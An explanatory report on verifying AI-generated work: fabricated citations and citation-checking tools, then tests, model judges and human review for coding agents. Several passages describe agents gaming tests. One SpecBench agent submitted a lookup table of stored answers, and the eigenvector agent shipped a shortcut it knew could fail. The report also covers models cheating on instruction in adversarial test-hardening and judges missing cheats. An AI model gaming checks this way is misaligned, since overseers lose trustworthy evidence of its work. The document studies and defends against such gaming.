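Zhao and colleagues (May 2026) estimated that papers from 2025 in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central would contain about 147,000 references to non-existent works. They projected the figure from data up to August, based on the rise in untraceable references since 2022.

The new wording is longer, but each addition resolves one of the disagreements in the table. Rounding the number also helps, since nobody can project such a total to the last digit.

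The sentence reports the estimate faithfully, but the estimate could still be too high, because the excess includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2022. For example, if authors began to cite more works that the databases don't cover, those references would count as invented. There is decent evidence that language models are the main cause. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more untraceable references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers.

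The estimate could also be too low. The method checks only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors. It may also accept a fake reference that several papers have copied from one another. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure very likely to be a lower bound.

### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues found a small proportion of invented references in many papers. They had expected that a few authors might be producing papers full of them. The share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.02 to 2 percentage points, depending on the collection. Authors who cited non-existent works had published less before 2023 than comparable authors, by 27% in PubMed Central and 62% to 73% on the preprint servers.

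To see what arXiv's moderators catch, the researchers obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were non-existent, far above the rate in accepted papers. The moderators weren't systematically checking reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these papers for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still passed moderation.

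Journals don't catch many invented references either. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. That share may be somewhat too high, because some of the unmatched references were probably real works missing from the databases, and authors had no reason to remove those.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

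In a second audit, published in *The Lancet* the same month, researchers did identify individual fakes. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), from the lead author's university, reports that they checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers.

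CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that followed each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the reference. A mismatched reference counted as fabricated if no work with the cited title turned up in four databases, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

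Zhao and colleagues' audit estimates twice as many fake references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit was finding 51.3 fake references per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references it could check. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August is about twenty times that percentage.

Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. This probably explains much of the gap, because an invented work is less likely than a real one to have an identifier. The *Lancet* researchers' program was right 91% of the time when it called a reference fake, but they didn't measure how many fakes it missed. Their total is therefore better evidence that specific fakes exist than of how many there are. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better guide to the scale, but it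 depends on the baseline. Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024, so that trend is more certain than either total.

News reports have also misstated the *Lancet* figures. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* states at one point that more than 4,000 *papers* contained fake citations, but the number of affected papers was 2,810. CIDRAP writes that "91% of 2,564 papers affected" had one or two fakes, but 2,564 is 91% of the 2,810 affected papers.

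### Fetching the source

The verifier has to fetch the source itself, using the title or identifier, because a passage the generator supplies may be misquoted or leave out the part that matters. For example, if the generator had supplied only the abstract of Zhao and colleagues' paper, the verifier would not have seen the projection. *CompareDR* likewise doesn't let its checker treat the report's own text as evidence.

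The verifier should save what it fetched, with the date and a hash, so that others can repeat the check. It should also save any supplement, since Zhao and colleagues put the details of their calculation in a separate document.

Fetching doesn't always go smoothly:

| Problem | What to do | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The full text is behind a paywall | Use a library's access or an open copy from the authors, and record which version it is | The check is inconclusive, unless the abstract alone refutes the sentence |
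| The page has changed or disappeared | Look for an archived copy from around the date when the generator used it | Inconclusive. A dead link doesn't show that the page never supported the sentence |
| The generator could have written the page | Find a source that existed before the task began, from a publisher the generator can't influence | Inconclusive, however well the page matches |

A reader can use an abstract to catch an error more easily than to confirm a claim. The words "a conservative estimate" in Zhao and colleagues' abstract are enough to reject the word "found", but confirming the rewritten sentence requires reading the results section.

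The last problem in the table can arise even without a scheming generator. Models already write a good deal of the web, so a verifier checking one model's invention may come across another's. A June 2026 post in Techdirt's *hallucinations* archive lists five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

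Scholarly databases have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cite but nobody can locate. Tong and colleagues describe an invented survey of language models whose title and authors appeared on a web page. The reference's identifier led to a different paper, but three other checking methods accepted the reference, and one gave the web page as its evidence. The first stage therefore requires the work itself, or a record from whoever published it, and ignores pages that only repeat the reference.

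### What automatic checkers catch

Several tools now automate the first two stages. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, CiteCheck, which searches scholarly databases for the work that best fits a reference. A language model then compares that work with the reference and gives a score from 0 to 10, and fixed thresholds turn the score into one of three labels. "Exact" means the reference is right, "minor" means the work exists but some details are wrong, and "major" means no real work fits.

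CiteCheck labeled 88.9% of the test references correctly, compared with about 83% for the best language model without it. The test was fairly artificial because Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 real physics references and had GPT-4o-mini corrupt about two thirds of them. Since 85% of the originals were on arXiv, most were easy to look up.

Tong and colleagues tested their own tool, CiteAnchor, on references from actual papers. It checks the title, authors and other details separately, and distinguishes contradictory details from missing ones. For instance, if a database record gives no year, the record neither confirms nor refutes the year in the reference. In one case, seven of the ten cited authors were missing from the real paper's complete list of 13. CiteAnchor rejected the reference, but three other methods accepted it. Two wrongly stated that the author lists matched, and the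 third attributed the difference to shortened or differing records.

The table compares several methods on 467 faulty and 2,889 correct references:

| Method | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without searching | 120 (26%) | 54 (2%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| CiteAudit, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 (77%) | 120 (4%) |
| CiteAudit, with Gemini 3 Flash | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
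| CiteAnchor, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 (81%) | 54 (2%) |

CiteAnchor clearly beats CiteAudit when both use the same model. With Gemini 3 Flash, CiteAudit catches more faulty references but raises almost three times as many false alarms.

Even a false-alarm rate of 2% causes trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose that 0.39% of references are fake, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. Out of 10,000 references, CiteAnchor would catch about 32 of the 39 fakes and also flag about 186 correct ones, so only one flag in seven would be right. In practice the share should be somewhat higher, because CiteAnchor also looks for wrong authors, which the 0.39% leaves out. But nobody should remove a reference, let alone punish an author, because of a flag alone. (ACL's organisers, for example, confirmed each flagged reference by hand before rejecting a paper.)

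In a test from July 2026, Badalova and Mayr found far more false alarms. They ran five tools on 104 references from three documents, after checking by hand that 71 were correct and 33 had problems:

| Tool | Problems missed (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

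Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but every tool flagged more than a quarter of the correct references. Many of the tools had to extract the references from PDF files, which introduces errors that Tong and colleagues avoided by supplying each reference as text. Other causes that Badalova and Mayr mention include incomplete records and databases that don't cover the cited work.

Works that the databases don't cover are a particular problem for authors in small fields or languages other than English. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten language models for references and classified 11% to 57% of the references as invented, depending on the model. His program counted a reference as invented if none of three databases had a good match for it. A second model searched the web for 75 of these references and found that eight were real. "Not found" should therefore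 be treated as inconclusive until a person has tried the publisher's site or a library catalogue.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

None of these tools reaches the fifth stage, where AI research tools seem to fail most often. In Jeong's test of biomedical agents, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations did not lead to a paper. Of the rest, a model judge classified 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A judge from a different model family classified 10.6% this way, and no medical experts checked either figure.

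*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the attached claims only 39% to 77% of the time, according to a model judge calibrated by hand. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would therefore think the citations much more reliable than they are.

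More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect models confuse facts when combining too many sources. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

Other measurements are less alarming. For *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers read 240 cited claims in AI-written reports on companies seeking investment and judged that the sources fully supported 84.2% and at least partly supported 93.3%. Still, 14 of the 20 reports needed correcting, most often because a claim overstated its source, as in the example about Zhao and colleagues. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the sources supported 78%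 of the claims from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with web search.

These figures differ partly because the tools and subjects differ, but the choice of judge also matters a great deal. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search with two models. MiniCheck, a specialised checking model, rated 28.8% of them unsupported, while a general language model rated 11.0% unsupported. Both rejected 8.7%, and at least one rejected 31.1%. Without a human check, nobody can tell where in that range the true rate lies.

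Results also depend on which sentences a citation is taken to cover. Onweller and colleagues assume that a citation at the end of a passage covers every uncited sentence before it. This may have lowered their scores, because some of those sentences may never have come from the source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to decide which earlier sentences an uncited sentence depends on, then checks it against the sources cited for them. In one example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a type of solar cell, then explains the efficiency in an uncited sentence. *DEER* checks the explanation against the same source, but leaves a later claim that the panels can survive a hurricane out of the check because it can't be linked to an earlier source.

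Models also exaggerate how closely a source matches the question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models described some of the papers they had received as near matches for a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such descriptions, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. This error is hard to notice because the paper is real and relevant, and only the closeness of the match is wrong.

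Sometimes the evidence for a claim is on a different page from the one cited. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial share of claims had support only in a source cited elsewhere in the same answer, or in a search result that the answer never cited. Such a citation fails because a reader who follows it won't find the evidence. The repair is to run all five stages on the page that has the evidence, then cite that page instead.

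## Where a protected test still gives the wrong verdict, and what a judge adds

Locking a test keeps the generator from changing it, but doesn't make it a good test. The agent couldn't change the generated tests for `parse_date`, but none of them included text that the parser should reject.

Tests can also reject good work because they check for details that nobody asked for. A program can pass a sound test even though its maintainers would reject the code. A model judge that reads the work can catch some of these errors, but it also makes mistakes.

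### Tests that try too little

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real users would, and add no requirements beyond the written specification. A reference program passes both sets for every task. The measure is

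> gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up its answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the version with the best visible score, so it discarded this compiler in favour of the table. A developer who generates several solutions and keeps the one that passes the most visible tests can make the same mistake.

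Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. In one database program, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table, so any query that joined and grouped failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but they agree that this agent wasn't cheating on purpose. The gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate how well a program works.

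The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Below 10,000 lines the largest gap was 21 points, and above 25,000 it reached 100. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

Showing the agents additional tests that combined features cut the average gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, probably because the combinations were hard to get right.

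Even a long, respected test suite can have the blind spot in the date parser example. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a C compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests on *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gives a function too many arguments. The standard suite couldn't reveal this problem because it contains only valid programs.

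Narrow tests also mislead about speed. In earlier experiments, members of the same team had models speed up small routines for graphics processors. The models had access to each routine's speed when run alone, while the researchers also measured how fast a whole AI model trained with the routine. In 73.8% of cases, the routine got faster without speeding up training.

#### Too few inputs

A test can check the right property but cover too few cases. Sun and colleagues found an example in Terminal-Bench while trying out Agent-as-a-Verifier.

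The task was about eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a vector *v* that *A* stretches or shrinks without otherwise changing its direction, so that *Av* = λ*v* for some number λ, the eigenvalue. The agent had to find the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector faster than a standard library does, for any matrix up to 10 by 10, with *Av* and λ*v* equal up to rounding. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the agent's code used a shortcut. Whenever *b* was not zero, it returned a multiple of

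> *v* = (*b*, λ − *a*)

The algebra is right, but the subtraction goes wrong on a computer if λ and *a* are almost equal. The benchmark gave the code full marks. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that broke it, with *a* and *b* both about −5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, *c* = −0.53 and *d* = 0.93. Here the true λ differs from *a* by less than 1, but at that size the nearest numbers the computer can store are about 67 million apart. The code therefore calculated λ − *a* as zero and returned (−1, 0), which gives

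> *Av* = (5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, 0.53)
>
> λ*v* = (5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, 0)

The second entries should match, and they don't. The standard library handles the same matrix correctly, so the task was possible.

The benchmark's two correctness tests use the same random seed, so together they check only one matrix of each size. Its speed test generates 100 more of each size but never checks the answers. Checking them would be an easy improvement, but it probably wouldn't have caught this fault, because the agent had tried 500 such matrices of each size without an error. The agent then tried matrices whose entries differed greatly in magnitude, saw a 2-by-2 case fail, and submitted the shortcut anyway.

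Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. That label is debatable, since few users would encounter such a matrix, although the agent did have evidence of the fault. Still, the task covered every matrix of the permitted sizes, so one failure refutes the claim.

### Tests that reject good work

SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark on which Cursor found agents looking up fixes, also contains broken tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, counted 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken.

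| Fault | Error it tends to cause |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details of the code that the task never mentions | False fail |
| The task omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce | False fail |
| The task description points towards the wrong behaviour | False fail |
| The tests check too little of what the task requests | False pass |

The engineers found tests that check too little in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review found them in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter flagged, so the estimates exclude any faults it missed.

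Most of these faults come from using tests for a purpose their developers never intended. The developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, so a test can require a name that they had agreed on but no outsider could guess.

The benchmark's scores also look odd given the audit. In eight months, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that are too easy, which could explain some of the passes. But in an earlier audit of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass underspecified tests if they had seen the problems in training, because they already had the missing information. A model that passes an overly strict test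 may therefore be recalling the problem from training.

Careful screening reduces these faults but doesn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and that the screening discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, researchers found that the tests for 26 of the 500 chosen tasks accepted wrong fixes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but has now withdrawn that recommendation too.

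One easily spotted sign of a faulty task is that every attempt at it fails. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those no attempt had solved than among those agents often solved. It's therefore worth checking the test before concluding that an unsolved task is hard.

### Passing work that people would reject

A change can fix the bug, pass a fair test and still not be what the project wants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. These four didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

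They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections must reflect taste or lost context rather than bad work. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected rate is 50%. Even after the correction, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

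Some of the rejected changes were ordinary false passes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now just about code quality.

The maintainers also looked at failed changes for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them, so overly strict tests were not the problem here.

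The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so we can't assume that "half" applies to current models. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. But a passing test supports only the claim that a change fixes the bug, and the claim that it is ready to merge needs different evidence.

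### Repairing a test by attacking it

A false pass is an input that the test should have rejected, so one can search for such inputs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first told three leading models to pass the tests of 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work, and the models succeeded on 323 of them (16%). Because the models were following instructions to cheat, this figure measures how many tasks are open to cheating, not how often agents cheat.

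The repair then goes round in a loop:

1. An attacking model tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a repairing model changes the test to block that kind of false pass.
3. An honest model attempts the task properly. The change to the test stays only if the honest attempt passes.

The loop ends when the attacking model has no new attacks to try or the budget is used up. The attacking model can read the test's code, which an ordinary agent wouldn't be able to do. Tasks that use the same scoring software share repairs.

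Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and measured the result with a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. KernelBench contains graphics-processor tasks like the one described above.

| Attempts that pass | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published methods | 62%, then 0% | 50%, then 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76%, then 0% | 39%, then 17% |
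| Honest attempts | 98%, then 98% | 76%, then 65% |

The second 98% came only after the researchers corrected the test. On KernelBench, they had saved time by replacing the honest model with one reference solution. That solution never used the standard method shown in the task's instructions, so the repairs could block the method without anyone noticing. The final version of the test rejected every honest attempt. After the researchers had a model relax two of the repairs, 98% of honest attempts passed again and the attacks still failed. The KernelBench figures come from a single task, though all the benchmark's tasks share the same scoring software.

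On Terminal-Bench, with an honest model in the loop, the repairs lowered the pass rate of honest attempts by 11 points. One repair checked solutions to a statistics task against a reference calculation, which blocked a fake but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula. The repairs still look worthwhile overall, because an honest attempt went from about twice to about four times as likely to pass as an attack without hints.

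Changing a test can't help if right and wrong work leave the same result, as with the customer's consent in the booking example. One Terminal-Bench task was to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but in the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same final state.

### What a model judge adds

A judge can read the code and notice a table of stored answers. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave model judges the statement of each programming puzzle and the agent's final code. On puzzles with clear instructions, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cheats.

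This is a good result, but the whole sample contained only 12 cases of cheating, about four of them on clear puzzles. On the nine ambiguous puzzles, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases of cheating. In both missed cases, the agent had matched a test whose expected answer was wrong. The judge couldn't see the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake. It makes sense to show a judge the tests as well.

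The held-out tests were much worse at identifying cheats. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, three were crude approximations, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a rare case. A few other approximations passed every test.

Held-out tests exposed more in *SpecBench*, partly because the researchers chose them differently. *EvilGenie* set aside a random 30% of each puzzle's existing tests, up to ten, so the held-out tests were the same kind as the visible ones, and a crude approximation that passed one set was likely to pass the other. *SpecBench* deliberately used its held-out tests to check something the visible tests did not.

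The studies also measured different things. *EvilGenie* tested whether the agent had cheated, while *SpecBench* tested whether the program worked. The failed database was an honest attempt, so a judge looking only for cheating might well have passed it. Held-out tests are better for finding wrong results, provided they differ enough from the visible ones, and judges are better for finding suspicious methods.

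Judges may do worse on bigger programs. Gabor and colleagues note that judges in ImpossibleBench were substantially less accurate on real software projects than on short puzzles. Ghosh's judge caught twice as many cheats as fixed rules did, but it was tested only on short puzzles. For claims that depend on comparing numbers, ARATest's ordinary code did better than a judge given the same evidence.

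#### A judge or a written check?

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's fresh judgments with checking programs the same model had written, using 48 tasks that involved online office tools such as Slack. For each task, the researchers changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result. They then tried the old program, a program written for the new data, and a fresh judgment. All three could look up the same records.

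| Model and method | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, old program | 89.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, new program | 91.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, fresh judgment | 100% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek Pro, old program | 88.5% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek Pro, new program | 90.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Pro, fresh judgment | 97.4% | 2.1% |

The judges accepted more of the correct work than the new programs did, but also more of the wrong work. A judge is more likely to accept an unexpected but valid solution.

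Some of the programs worked only for the example they were written from. One task required the agent to leave an item's status unchanged. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the program to check this, so the program always required "Active". When the status started as "Dormant", the program rejected work that correctly left it alone and accepted work that wrongly changed it to "Active".

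Ning and colleagues then let such programs decide when an agent's work was ready, having first tested each program on outcomes whose correct verdict they knew. The agent delivered correct work from both of its saved starting points in 32 of 33 cases where the program had made no errors in that test, but in only 1 of 11 where the program had made at least one. Sometimes a faulty program rejected correct work, and the agent, told only that something was wrong, changed the work and broke it. Difficult tasks could cause both faulty checks and faulty work, so this comparison may exaggerate the effect of faulty programs. Even so, trying a verifier on a few known right and wrong examples takes little effort, and a verifier that fails them is too unreliable to use.

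### When judges err

Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a judge's verdict depended on how the work was presented, the order of the options, or whether the judge's own model had written the work. This is another reason for the judge to form a view from the task, the tests and the delivered files before reading the generator's report.

A judge can share the generator's mistakes. For example, if both misunderstand the calendar in the same way, the judge will approve an incorrect date parser. Several judges can also share a mistake, which makes their error rates hard to measure. In Huang, Xu and colleagues' *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a panel of models that saw only code and scores missed 6.5% of confirmed cheats and flagged none of 102 honest submissions. But other models had confirmed the cheats, so any cheat that fooled both groups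 is missing from the count. Having a person review some of the work helps, and using a judge from a different developer may help too.

A protected test can still give the wrong verdict if it relies on evidence the generator can edit. In one customer-service task that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent's database showed no identity check, but a verifier written by an ordinary coding agent accepted the run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. *Veritas* wrote a verifier that relied on the database and rejected the run. A judge that reads only the conversation could make the first verifier's mistake, however capable it is.

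### How well models write verifiers from the task alone

If a model could turn any task into a reliable test, people would have much less to do. *Veritas* attempts this without a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of each benchmark's official tests, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official tests were visibly faulty. Their measure of agreement corrects for chance and counts a missing verdict as an error:

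| Benchmark | Kind of work | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | 0.72 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.55 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.47 |

If *Veritas* and the official tests each passed half of the attempts, they would agree half of the time by chance. A score of 0.79 would then mean that they agree on about 90% of attempts, and a score of 0.47 that they agree on about 74%.

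The verifiers erred mostly by failing correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Without a set of attempts to test a verifier on, which is the usual safeguard, the model tends to guess at details and then require them. Much of the system's success came from nine short rules for writing verifiers, such as making each comparison as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. Removing these rules cut agreement on the customer-service tasks from 0.79 to 0.25, because the model added more conditions and rejected more correct work.

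The official tests tended to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong work. This makes the scores slightly unfair to *Veritas*, since a verifier is marked wrong when it correctly rejects work the official test accepts. It also suggests using both kinds of test, since work that passes both a lenient official test and a strict model-written one is probably right. If the two disagree, a person should check the work.

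For now, a model-written verifier is useful as a draft. It can't be the only check, at least on command-line tasks, because it would reject more than half of the known correct solutions.

A model may be more useful for reviewing tests that already exist. The Qwen Team found its faulty training tasks with a judge that explored each task and decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. The judge was scored against human labels on a measure that combines missed and mistaken answers. It scored between 91 and 95 out of 100 on clarity, but at best 81 on whether the tests matched. Removing the faulty tasks it found still improved training, so an imperfect judge can be worth using.

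### Dividing the work between tests, judges and people

*The Verification Horizon* compares tests, judges and human experts by cost, closeness to what the user wants, and resistance to gaming. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Judges are also cheap and can check more of it, but a strong generator can learn to exploit them, particularly in training. Human experts do well on closeness and resistance to gaming, but they are expensive.

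A sensible rule is to let tests decide whatever a program can decide, use judges to look for what the tests leave out, and leave disagreements and matters of preference to people. For the date parser, this would mean:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does every week date from 1900 to 2100 give the right day? | The test |
| Did the agent special-case any inputs? Does the request imply anything that no test covers? | A judge raises objections, and a person or a new test settles them |
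| May the parser stop accepting "2026-12-5"? Is the code fit to merge? | The owner |

A judge shouldn't be able to overrule a failed test. If it flags the test as wrong, a person should decide, as with the mistaken example for 2027. If it flags work that passed, it should try to produce a counterexample, like the matrix that broke the eigenvector shortcut. Anyone could run the shortcut on that matrix to confirm the failure, and the matrix can now become a permanent test.

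Suppose that 600 of 1,000 pieces of work are right, and that the test passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 570 right pieces and 40 wrong ones. A judge then reads these 610 and objects to three quarters of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. A person examines only the 87 pieces the judge objected to, instead of all 610. If the person classifies all 87 correctly, the share of accepted work that is wrong falls from 6.6% to 1.7%.

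The calculation assumes that the judge catches three quarters of what the test misses, which would be far too optimistic if the judge and the test share blind spots. Nobody can tell from the flagged work whether they do, so the person should also read a random sample of the 523 unflagged pieces. Ten of those are wrong, so a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one, and each error found can become a new test. If an error would do serious harm, the person should read all 523.
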